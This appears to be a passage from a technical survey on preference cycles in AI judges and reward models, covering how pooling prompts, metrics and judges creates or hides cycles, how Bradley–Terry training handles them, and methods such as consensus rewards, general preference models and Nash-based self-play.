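Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, is a less reliable remedy. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) separates variation between repeated calls from variation between prompt wordings. At lower temperatures, Qwen and Gemma judges gave the same answer more often across repeated calls, but the estimated effect of the wording increased. A judge that always gives the same answer under one wording may follow a different ordering under another.

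To apply the limit of 2 to feedback data, a developer would have to repeat each comparison in a triad with the same wording, and equally often in both orders. If the true rates were Si's 90%, 90% and 40%, the developer would need about 65 answers per pair for an 80% chance of detecting that their sum exceeds 2.

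## Pooling across prompts, judges and criteria

Developers usually combine many judgements before using them. A leaderboard adds up results over hundreds of prompts, a benchmark may combine accuracy with speed, and a labelling pipeline may merge the verdicts of several AI judges. Pooling can remove cycles, but it can also create cycles that no single prompt, metric or judge produced.

### How adding up prompts hides or creates cycles

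Suppose an AI judge compares models X, Y and Z on 100 prompts, and its preferences form a cycle on 20 of them.

| Prompts | X beats Y | Y beats Z | X beats Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with the ranking X, Y, Z | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 12 where X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 with the opposite cycle | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total wins out of 100 | 92 | 92 | 88 |

The totals give a clear ranking, even though the judge's preferences formed a cycle on a fifth of the prompts. Cycles in opposite directions cancel, and the four left over could reverse a result only if the models were nearly tied on the other prompts.

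Random error also shrinks as results accumulate. In *Game Arena* (2026), eight models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify who is secretly working against them. The full results contain no cycles, but some appear in smaller subsets of the games.

Now suppose the judge is transitive on every prompt, but the ranking depends on the type of prompt.

| Type of prompt | Ranking | X beats Y | Y beats Z | Z beats X |
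|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 coding | X, Y, Z | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 35 creative writing | Y, Z, X | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 25 factual | Z, X, Y | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Total wins out of 100 | | 65 | 75 | 60 |

The totals form a cycle. Adding more prompts in the same proportions won't remove it, but changing the proportions can. If coding made up 55 of the 100 prompts, X would beat Z and the models would rank X, Y, Z. With these three rankings, a cycle requires every type to supply less than half of the prompts, so the mix of prompts determines whether there is a cycle.

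*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* tries to prevent cycles by filtering prompts. GPT-5.2 rewords each prompt several times, a judge compares all the models on every version, and the researchers discard versions with too many cycles before fitting Bradley–Terry scores. Filtering can remove noisy prompts, but it would remove nothing from the second example, where no prompt has a cycle.

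*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) instead trains a model to predict a separate set of Bradley–Terry scores for each prompt, so coding and writing can have different leaderboards. Pooling across people raises the same problem. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single set of scores can misrepresent users who want different things from a model.

### Whole models seldom form cycles

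Xu and colleagues compared 20 models, which make 1,140 groups of three, and found no cycles when they averaged over both presentation orders. They suggest that the other prompts outweighed the few with violations. The result also means that no three of these models had strengths on different AlpacaEval prompts opposed enough to create a cycle.

The margins were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, whereas Bradley–Terry predicts 68% from the two models' results against GPT-4o.

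Xu and colleagues trace such mismatches to violations on individual prompts. Pooling can produce them without any. Suppose there are two equally common types of prompt, and the judge fits Bradley–Terry exactly on each:

| Prompts | GPT-4-Turbo beats GPT-4o | GPT-4o beats Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4-Turbo beats Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (made up) | 27% | 88% | 73% |
| Type 2 (made up) | 73% | 48% | 71% |
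| Average | 50% | 68% | 72% |

The averages match the observed rates, so those three rates can't show whether the judge was inconsistent on any prompt.

Inconsistent margins are enough to make a leaderboard depend on its reference model, even without a cycle. GPT-4-Turbo ties with GPT-4o when GPT-4o is the reference, but ranks ahead of it when Claude 3 Opus is the reference. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each in turn as the reference. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings, and on average, two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models.

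Some of that movement is probably sampling error. A win rate over AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points. Qwen1.5-72B and Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, are less than a point apart on AlpacaEval's own leaderboard.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to all the results. With an adjustment for length, this raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so the improvement means that about four more pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking. The full tournament compares each model with 19 opponents, but a version that matches each new model with opponents of similar strength did almost as well with about five.

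Human votes on whole models also show little sign of lasting cycles. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beat every other selected model in a set of Chatbot Arena votes, although the votes violated stricter forms of transitivity. This rules out any cycle that includes GPT-4, but not cycles among the other models.

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) examined 244,978 Arena match-ups among 57 models and 2,858 match-ups among 11 models from SLAM, a more controlled evaluation. They report that inconsistencies in both datasets were not statistically significant under Kendall's test, the older approach that Singh and Davidov found weak at detecting misfit.

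They also checked whether, when one model beat a second and the second beat a third, a Bradley–Terry ranking kept the three in that order. It did for 77% of these groups in the Arena data and 57% in SLAM. The SLAM data average only 52 match-ups per pair, so the majority winner in many pairs could be wrong by chance.

### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

With enough votes, researchers can detect departures from Bradley–Terry that have nothing to do with cycles. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models to test whether people judge closely related models differently. They added a multiplier, k, to the usual formula:

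log-odds that i beats j = k × (score of i − score of j)

For unrelated models, k is 1. A larger value means that the better model wins more often than its lead in score implies. Leaving out ties, the researchers estimated these values:

| Relationship | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 |
| Other models from the same company | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 |

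A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied a win rate of 60.3%.

Bakshi and colleagues draw on an old idea from the theory of choice. When two options are nearly identical, people compare them on the few details that differ, so even a small advantage can decide the choice. Personal taste counts for more when the options are very different. In the Arena votes, related models also tied more often, and the estimate for versions falls to 1.19 when a tie counts as half a win for each side.

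This is misfit rather than a cycle, because a positive multiplier changes the size of a lead but never its direction, so the model with the higher score remains the favourite in every pair. Strong stochastic transitivity can still fail. Suppose a new version has a score of 1, the old version 0 and a rival −0.1. If k is 1.37 for the two versions and 1 for the other pairs, the new version beats the old one 80% of the time, the old one beats the rival 52% of the time, and the new one beats the rival 75% of the time. Strong transitivity requires that last figure to be at least 80%, but the three models still have a clear ranking.

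The correction therefore barely changed the leaderboard. The corrected and original rankings had a rank correlation of 0.9999, no two related models swapped places, and no model moved by more than 8 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. About 89% of votes were between unrelated models, and the original formula needed no correction for those. The misfit matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new model beats its old one.

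Pooling over prompts may be part of the cause, since related models tend to do well on the same prompts. To test this, Bakshi and colleagues had four AI judges choose the best of two or three responses to each of 200 prompts. If one score per response determined the choices, adding a third response would not change the odds between the other two. With all prompts pooled, adding a near-copy of one response took votes mostly from the original, shifting the log-odds by 0.10. Within prompts, the average shift was 0.03, with an interval that included zero, though two of the four judges still showed a clear effect.

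The Arena votes suggest the opposite. In a newer set of 135,634 votes, the researchers gave each model a separate score for each of 20 topics, and the multipliers rose slightly instead of shrinking. Twenty broad topics can't capture every difference between prompts, so it is still unclear how much of the misfit comes from pooling.

### When metrics vote

A benchmark can create a cycle without any judge. HELM, a public framework for testing language models, records several metrics for each model, including results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, gave each metric one vote on every pair of models. On formal logic, three of the models had these results:

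| Model | Accuracy | Time | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter outputs are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Preferring the model that wins on more metrics therefore produces a cycle. The same rule could produce cycles among May's students, who compared partners' qualities instead of metrics.

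The last of these wins is unconvincing because GPT-3.5 is 25 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4, and it wins only by being 0.08 seconds faster and about a sixth of a character shorter.

Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched every combination of three metrics out of six for any three models that formed a cycle. With more than 20 models, each subject had roughly 30,000 chances to produce one.

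A separate analysis gives a better idea of how common such cycles are. It covered 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, and the majority vote was transitive in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. With three models and three metrics, 1.7% of cases had a cycle, against 5.6% for random rankings. The choice of metrics made a large difference:

| Metrics | Cases with a transitive majority |
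|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 100% |
| Two measures of accuracy, plus time or length | 99.94% |
| One measure of accuracy, plus time and length | 80.84% |

The accuracy measures differ only in how strictly they match the model's answer to the correct one, so they nearly always agree, and two of them can outvote speed or length on almost every pair. The 99.94% therefore reflects accuracy having two of the three votes, and isn't evidence that accuracy and speed are compatible. Whoever chooses the metrics can remove most cycles by including near-duplicates, or create them by adding measures that conflict.

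*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles when it compared four models on a financial text task under 45 scoring policies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat each of the other models under a majority of the policies. The policies are all ways of scoring one task, so the result is closer to a vote among accuracy measures than to a contest between accuracy and speed.

Averaging each model's ranks across the metrics always gives an order, but the order can depend on which other models are included. On high school world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it, although neither model's results had changed. Gordienko and colleagues found such flips in 44 of the 57 subjects.

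A weighted sum of the actual measurements avoids both problems if the weights are fixed in advance. Someone must then decide how many points of accuracy a second is worth, a trade-off that is not explicit in a vote. If a developer prefers to vote, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, they recommend reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choosing from that group according to the purpose of the test.

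They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning tests, with accuracy, training time and prediction time as the metrics. Forty datasets gave a full ranking and another 21 had an overall winner. Eighteen of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

### Merging several AI judges

*Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines AI judges' preferences into one ranking. Each judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and the researchers add up the judges' preferences on each pair to get a weight. They then remove the set of preferences with the smallest total weight needed to eliminate all cycles. Finding this set is slow when there are many responses, so they use a fast approximation. Finally, they rank each response by how many others it beats, directly or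 through a chain of wins.

Merging alone can remove a cycle, because consistent judges can outvote one whose preferences form a cycle. In other cases the judges really disagree, and their merged preferences form a cycle that the removal step has to break. Suppose three judges rank the responses A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5 votes to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The weakest result is C over A, so the method drops it and ranks the responses A, B, C. That overrules the four of seven judges who preferred C to A, even though no judge was inconsistent.

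Hu and colleagues prove that, with enough judges, their method recovers the true order with high probability. The proof assumes that a true order exists and that the judges err independently, each getting any pair right more than half the time. Whether adding judges reduces cycles depends on these assumptions. The table below shows two cases. In the first, the judges share one ranking and err independently, with a 20% chance of error on each pair. In the second, each judge holds a ranking chosen at random from ABC, BCA and CAB.

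| Number of judges | Majority cycles with independent errors | Majority cycles with three rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0% |
| 3 | 9% | 22% |
| 5 | 5% | 37% |
| Very many | Near 0% | Near 100% |

Adding judges averages out random errors, but it also makes it more likely that all three competing rankings are represented. If a shared bias produces the same cycle in each judge's preferences, adding more judges with that bias won't remove it.

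Weak judges can add cycles even when there is one true ranking. A judge with a 5% error rate produces cycles in just under 5% of triads. If a developer adds two judges with 35% error rates and gives all three equal votes, the majority is wrong on 14.5% of pairs and the cycle rate rises to 12%. *Who can we trust?* estimates judges' reliability, and weighting their votes by it could prevent this increase.

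Hu and colleagues present their method as a response to frequent cycles. GPT-4o's preferences contained a cycle in 64% of sets of ten responses to programming problems and 38% of sets for mathematics problems. These rates are high mainly because the sets are large. If GPT-4o made independent errors, error rates of about 2.8% and 1.3% would produce this many cycles, close to the rates that would explain the cycles in Liu and colleagues' sets of four.

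To test the method, Hu and colleagues had three small models choose the best of ten responses from Qwen2-72B on five benchmarks. The responses each judge chose alone averaged 52.0 to 52.7. Merging the judges' preferences raised the average to 54.9, and removing cycles raised it to 56.1, so merging accounted for more of the gain. The full method averaged 55.1 with two judges, 56.1 with three and 56.4 with four.

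The results also depended on whether cycles were removed before or after merging the judges' preferences. In a test that ranked 30 models, merging first gave an average correlation of 72.5% with AlpacaEval's ranking, while removing each judge's cycles first and then combining the resulting rankings gave 67.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to information lost when each judge's preferences become a ranking.

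These scores measure the quality of the final choices, not the number of cycles left after merging. The removal step eliminates every cycle, whether it came from mistakes or from judges with different standards. To tell these causes apart, a developer would need to count the cycles in the merged preferences before removing any, and check whether the count falls as more independent judges are added.

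## What training does with cycles

A reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent a cycle, so training turns the cycle into a tie or a ranking, depending partly on how often judges compared each pair. Some developers delete judgements until no cycles remain, while others use models and training methods that can represent cycles.

### What a single score learns

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 90% of the time each, and that judges compare every pair equally often. The developer adjusts the scores to minimise the average loss, which for each label is

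loss = −ln P(the chosen response beats the rejected one)

If all three scores are equal, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts 50% for every pair and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. A model that could predict 90% for each pair would have a loss of 0.325, but no set of scores gives a lower average loss than equal scores. For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C lower the loss to 0.413 on A-or-B and on B-or-C but raise it to 1.927 on C-or-A, so the average rises to 0.918.

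A general condition explains the result. At the lowest loss, every response i satisfies

sum over rivals j of n(i, j) × [P(i beats j) − σ(r(i) − r(j))] = 0

where n(i, j) is the number of times judges compared i with j, and P(i beats j) is the share of those comparisons that i won. In other words, the scores predict the right total number of wins for each response, even if they get individual pairs wrong. In the cycle, each response wins 90% of comparisons with one rival and 10% with the other, which is half overall. Equal scores predict exactly that.

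The developer then tunes the language model using the reward and a penalty for changing too much. Together, these multiply each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward score and β is the strength of the penalty. A balanced cycle gives the three responses equal scores, so they stay in their original proportions, and the effect on the tuned model is the same as that of a three-way tie.

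### Average win rates and uneven comparisons

If judges compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores rank the responses by average win rate, a method voting theorists call the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count when annotators' choices depend on hidden context.

The Borda count, which ranks responses by average win rate, can turn an uneven cycle into a ranking. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 80% and C beats A 60%. The average win rates are 65% for A, 45% for B and 40% for C. The reward model ranks A first and C last, although C usually beats A.

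That ranking at least reflects the strength of the preferences, but the scores can rank the responses even in a perfectly balanced cycle if judges compare some pairs more often than others. Suppose the original cycle, with 90% on every pair, comes from 100 comparisons of A with B, 100 of B with C and only 10 of C with A. The best-fitting scores put A 1.48 points above B and B 1.48 above C. They predict that A beats C 95% of the time, but in the data C beats A 90% of the time. With β set to 1, tuning would multiply the ratio of A's probability to C's by about 19.

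The pair that judges compared least determines which ranking results:

| Pair with 10 comparisons instead of 100 | Ranking learned |
|---|---|
| C and A | A, B, C |
| A and B | B, C, A |
| B and C | C, A, B |

A developer could accidentally cause this imbalance, for example by discarding comparisons whose verdict changed with the presentation order. If most of the discarded comparisons were between C and A, the reward model would learn the first ranking.

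### Consensus rewards

Some developers train without a reward model. They sample a group of responses to each prompt, have an AI judge compare every pair, and use each response's win rate within the group as its reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

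Liu and colleagues replace the win rates in this procedure with what they call topological consensus rewards. Their method puts the responses in an order and ignores the judgements that contradict it:

1. Place any response with no losses at the front, and any with no wins at the back.
2. If there are no such responses, place the one with the largest surplus of wins over losses at the front.
3. Repeat with the responses that remain, filling the places from the outside in.
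4. Delete every judgement in which a later response beat an earlier one.
5. Reward each response with its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

This is a fast approximation, so it may delete more judgements than necessary, but it deletes nothing if they contain no cycle.

Suppose a judge prefers four responses in the order A, B, C, D, except that it prefers D to A. A and B then have two wins each, and C and D have one each, so win rates can't separate A from B or C from D. The method has to break the tie between A and B. If it places A first, the others follow in the order B, C, D, with rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2 for A to D, and it deletes only D's win over A. If it places B first, it deletes A's win over B, which fitted the judge's overall order, and at least one more judgement.

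When a group has only three responses and they form a cycle, the tie-break determines the whole ranking. The rewards are then 1, 0 and −1, whereas consistent judgements would give 2, 0 and −2. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which removes this difference, so the arbitrary ranking affects training as strongly as a consistent one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less able to tell errors from correct judgements in groups of three.

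They tested the method by training Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. GPT-4.1 then scored the trained models on Arena-Hard. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Reward used in training | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Win rates | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Win rates after deleting a random judgement from each loop | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
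| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Consensus rewards | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

If the runs are independent, the 1.3-point gain of consensus rewards over win rates has a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 2.8. Their 0.4-point gain over HodgeRank, which uses the scores from the Hodge decomposition, has an interval of about −1.1 to 1.9. Both intervals include zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that consensus rewards beat either alternative overall.

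The HodgeRank result is another reason for caution. When a judge compares every pair without ties, HodgeRank scores are proportional to wins minus losses, and GRPO's normalisation makes them identical to win rates. The 0.9-point difference between HodgeRank and win rates must therefore come from the treatment of ties, other implementation details or variation between runs.

Still, consensus rewards scored higher than win rates with all four sets of judging instructions that Liu and colleagues tried, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The instructions apparently used for the table above gave 51.8 for consensus rewards and 50.6 for win rates in this comparison. The gain was smallest with the cautious instructions, which also produced the fewest cycles, but the gains are too uncertain to show a trend.

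The gain was also uneven across subjects. Training on consensus rewards gave a score of 53.2 on coding questions, compared with 49.0 for win rates, but the scores were within half a point of each other on mathematics and creative writing. With Qwen3-8B and a different training algorithm, the overall gain was 0.6 points, and coding again improved most, from 49.6 to 51.7. Coding answers are more likely to have a correct order, so it makes sense that deleting contradictions would help more there.

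Cycles could affect training even though they appeared on only 6.7% of prompts, because that rate was for four responses per prompt and Liu and colleagues trained with groups of up to eight. If errors are independent and ties are ignored, an error rate that produces cycles in 6.7% of groups of four would produce them in roughly 40% of groups of eight.

### Cleaning a dataset before training

Yu and colleagues filter the data used to fine-tune an AI judge. In each of the cyclic groups of responses described earlier, they discard the labels that cause cycles and keep the transitive preferences.

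Fine-tuning on the filtered data reduced the paper's measure of intransitivity by 13.8% and the entropy of the judge's preferences by 0.088. The measure also counts pairs whose winner changes with presentation order, so some of the reduction could come from less position bias.

Human annotators also checked the labels. They agreed with one another on 34.4% of the discarded data and 52.6% of the retained data. The AI judge's labels matched human judgements on 51.2% of the discarded data and 80.6% of the retained data. Two people choosing at random between A, B and a tie would agree a third of the time, so the annotators may have been close to guessing on the discarded pairs.

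The largest of these cleaning projects doesn't look for cycles. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small part of the data using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had checked. This produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. After each round, the researchers trained a reward model and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong.

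The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. If a pair's label matched the prediction of the best reward model so far, the researchers kept the pair without relabelling it. If not, they used language models to judge the pair again. A separate check used a "gold" reward model trained only on human-checked labels. A pair passed this check if its original label matched the gold model's prediction and the judgment of either the language models or the best reward model.

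The method considers one pair at a time, but it can remove cycles, because labels that all agree with one single-score reward model can't form a cycle. Labels from the language models could still form cycles, but most public preference datasets have too few pairs per prompt for this to matter much.

In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve the initial reward model, while adding cleaned pairs steadily raised the model's scores. The final 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks. An experimental version, which also used discarded pairs with the winner and loser swapped, averaged 88.6%.

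Swapping labels worked much better here than in the experiment on consensus rewards, where reversing a random judgement in each loop scored slightly lower than deleting one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had evidence from other judges that the original label was wrong, whereas a loop shows only that its judgements are inconsistent, not which one to reverse.

Human checking also improved the reward model more than automatic filtering did. In a test on the first round of data, filtering by people raised the model's average score by 2.3 points, while filtering with language models alone raised it by 0.1. In a second test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. Those who also had written guidance for each pair and could use search engines and other tools raised it by 3.2. These gains show the value of correct labels in general, whether or not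 the incorrect ones were part of cycles.

### Removing cycles or removing hard pairs

Filtering out cycles disproportionately removes comparisons between closely matched responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 22% of triads are cyclic when each response beats the next-best one 60% of the time, but only 2% are when it does so 90% of the time. If a dataset had equal numbers of both kinds of triad, more than nine in ten cycles would come from the closely matched ones.

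The low human agreement on the labels that Yu and colleagues discarded fits this pattern. Their judge may have improved because it no longer trained on pairs that people couldn't reliably rank either, and a filter based on human disagreement might have worked just as well. To find out, a researcher could discard the same number of equally close pairs from prompts without cycles. If the judge improved by the same amount, the difficulty of the pairs would explain the gain.

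The random deletions in the experiment on consensus rewards come closer to a test of this kind. They broke up loops on the same prompts, but the score was the same as with no deletions. So if the gain from consensus rewards is real, it depends on which judgements the method deletes.

### Models that can represent a cycle

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a general preference model, which gives each response several numbers instead of a single score. In the smallest version, a response has two numbers, a and b, and the log-odds that response i beats response j are

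s(i, j) = a(i) × b(j) − b(i) × a(j)

Swapping the responses changes only the sign, so the model has no position bias. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a(i) − a(j), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

The two numbers place each response at a point on a plane. Response i beats response j if the anticlockwise turn from i to j around the centre is less than half a circle. Three points spaced evenly around a circle therefore form a cycle, because each is a third of a turn from the next. If every point is 1.59 units from the centre, each response beats the next 90% of the time.

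Larger versions sum several terms of this kind, and with enough terms they can reproduce any set of log-odds. They also take less compute than a model that reads two responses at a time. To compare 100 responses with each other, they process each response once, while that model would process 4,950 pairs.

The two-number version can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. If A, B and C form a cycle and D beats all three, then A, B and C would have to lie within the half-circle anticlockwise from D. But points that form a cycle surround the centre, so they can't fit within half a circle. Huang and colleagues prove that larger versions can represent some sets like this, but that for any fixed size there are cycles to which no such D can be added.

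Their hybrid model solves this by adding an ordinary score:

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + c(i, j)

Here c is a general preference model with a limited output range, which is -2.54 to 2.54 in the example with 90% preferences. If A, B and C each score 0 and D scores 3, then D beats each of them at least 61% of the time, whatever the cyclic part contributes.

The hybrid resembles the Hodge decomposition, but its two parts aren't cleanly separated. The cyclic part contains no ranking only if its numbers average zero across responses. In one trained model, the averages were 0.13 and −0.51, so the cyclic part may have captured some of the ranking, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A developer therefore can't use the size of c to measure how much cyclic preference the data contains.

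### Tests on constructed cycles

Both papers tested their models on constructed cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* used the four datasets described earlier, which it built from UltraFeedback's ratings by switching the criterion between pairs, so no judge had preferred the responses in a cycle.

On these datasets, the general preference model predicted 100% of the labels correctly, and Bradley–Terry reward models predicted 50.0% to 62.9%. A ranking can match at most two of the three labels in a three-way cycle, so a model that gives each response a single score can't exceed 67% accuracy on triads. The result confirms that the general model can fit cycles. But every set in the data was cyclic, so a model could do well by learning to complete a loop from the other pairs.

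An appendix also presents UltraFeedback examples as cycles that occur even when the criterion doesn't change. Ratings on one criterion always put responses in an order, so such cycles would have to come from another kind of judgement.

Huang and colleagues built similar cycles and added a fourth response that beat the other three. During training, accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, then to 100%. This pattern would result if the model first learned the three pairs that include the best response, while still guessing on the three in the cycle. The hybrid model learned faster and reached a higher final accuracy than a four-number general preference model. The two-number version failed to learn the cycle.

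These experiments show what the models can represent, not whether cycles are common in natural preferences or whether representing them improves a language model.

The gains on ordinary benchmarks are smaller and harder to attribute to cycles. On RewardBench, the best general preference model scored 82.3% against 74.9% for Bradley–Terry with Gemma-2B as the base, and 91.9% against 90.6% with Llama-3.1-8B. RewardBench compares one good response with one bad response per prompt, so no prompt can contain a cycle, and a model that gives each response a single score could in principle get every comparison right. Other differences in the general model's design or training must explain its advantage there. The best size also differed between the two bases, and choosing the size by benchmark score slightly favours the general model.

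Huang and colleagues used RewardBench 2, which has four responses for most prompts:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Best general model | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Each average has a sampling error of about 1.2 or 1.3 points, although differences between models are somewhat more precise because all of them answered the same prompts. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's results on the Ties section, where several answers are equally correct. With Llama-3.1-8B, the hybrid scored 74.5% there and the other two models scored 73.5%, a difference of one prompt out of 102.

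Tests of individual components also suggest that the differences are within the noise. The theory behind the hybrid requires a constraint on the length of the vector that represents each response. Removing that constraint from the larger Llama version raised its average from 70.7% to 71.3%, above the best result for the full model.

### Nash-based training

Even a model that represents cycles perfectly doesn't determine which response to favour, since every response in a cycle loses to another. Nash-based training looks for a mix of responses that no alternative beats on average. It treats training as a game between two language models, π and π′, which each produce a response to the same prompt:

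choose π to maximise the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing its mix. In the cycle with 90% on each pair, a model that always gives response A loses 90% of the time to one that always gives C, and the other two responses have the same weakness. Suppose instead that a model gives A, B and C with probabilities p(A), p(B) and p(C). Its win rates against the three responses are

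- **Against A:** 0.5 + 0.4 × [p(C) − p(B)]
- **Against B:** 0.5 + 0.4 × [p(A) − p(C)]
- **Against C:** 0.5 + 0.4 × [p(B) − p(A)]

For the model to avoid losing to any of the three responses, p(C) must be at least p(B), p(A) at least p(C), and p(B) at least p(A). All three probabilities must therefore be equal, so the model gives each response with probability one third. A user who asked the same question several times would receive different responses.

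When the cycle is uneven, the mix can differ sharply from a ranking by average win rate. In the earlier example, A beat B 90% of the time, B beat C 80% and C beat A 60%. The Nash solution is a mix of 37.5% A, 12.5% B and 50% C. C gets the largest share despite having the lowest average win rate, because it usually beats A, which would otherwise win most comparisons.

If one response beats every other, the solution is to give that response every time, even if the others form a cycle. Mixing responses is necessary only when none beats all the rest. Liu, Long and colleagues found that as the number of responses grows, the chance that one beats all the rest falls, but much more slowly than the chance that there are no cycles.

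Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward model, the Nash solution doesn't depend on how often judges compared each pair, as long as the estimated win rates are accurate. But some related methods train against a fixed opponent, which again gives each response a single score, its win rate against that opponent. In the balanced cycle, an opponent that always gives B would lead the model to A, and one that always gives C would lead it to B. Rankings on a leaderboard with a single reference model can likewise depend on which model is the reference.

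Self-play methods avoid a fixed opponent by training the model against its own latest version. In each round, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) makes responses more likely if they have high win rates against the current model:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × win rate against the current model)

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose the model starts with 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, and the cycle is the balanced one. The win rates are 54% for A, 38% for B and 58% for C. With η at 1, the next mix is 52% A, 27% B and 22% C.

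When the step is repeated, the mix circles around the solution of one third each and moves slightly further away with each round. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and Huang and colleagues prove that the average of all the models from training approaches the solution for their versions of self-play. Their experiments ran for three rounds and tested the model from each round, so the proofs don't guarantee that any of those models was close to a Nash equilibrium.

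### What happened to the trained models

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds with preferences from either a Bradley–Terry model or a general preference model. It used SPPO and its own General Preference Optimization (GPO), which replaces win rates with log-odds. GPT-4-Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval, which also reports a win rate adjusted for length.

| Preference model size and method | Adjusted win rate, Bradley–Terry and general | Unadjusted win rate, Bradley–Terry and general | Average length in tokens, Bradley–Terry and general |
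|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 40.0%, 36.1% | 42.1%, 45.6% | 2,136, 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 42.2%, 37.7% | 44.2%, 48.3% | 2,151, 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 42.6%, 39.5% | 40.9%, 41.6% | 1,948, 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 40.4%, 39.0% | 38.6%, 41.5% | 1,969, 3,249 |

The general preference model produced higher unadjusted win rates than the Bradley–Terry model in all four settings, but longer responses and lower length-adjusted win rates. The paper suggests that the general model may rate comprehensive answers more highly. When the researchers adjusted the training for length, the length-adjusted win rates after one round were almost equal, at 45.5% for Bradley–Terry and 45.6% for the general model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

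These results also show that self-play can be useful without cycles. Three rounds of SPPO with the 2B Bradley–Terry model, which can't represent a cycle, raised the starting model's adjusted win rate from 23.1% to 40.0%.

Huang and colleagues report better results for their hybrid. With preference models based on Gemma-2B, their full method won 46.8% of comparisons on an earlier version of Arena-Hard after three rounds, compared with 42.1% for SPPO with the general model and 40.9% for SPPO with the Bradley–Terry model. On AlpacaEval, the full method's adjusted win rate was 44.75%, 1.75 points above the hybrid with ordinary SPPO.

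The full method changes the weight of the hybrid's two parts in each round t:

s = (1 + 1/√t) × ranking part + (1 − 1/√t) × cyclic part

In the first round, the ranking part has a weight of 2 and the cyclic part 0. By the third round, the weights are about 1.58 and 0.42. Ordinary SPPO gives both parts a weight of 1 throughout, so the extra 1.75 points came from a schedule that gave less weight to the cyclic part and more to the ranking part. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

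## Which sources to preserve and which to remove

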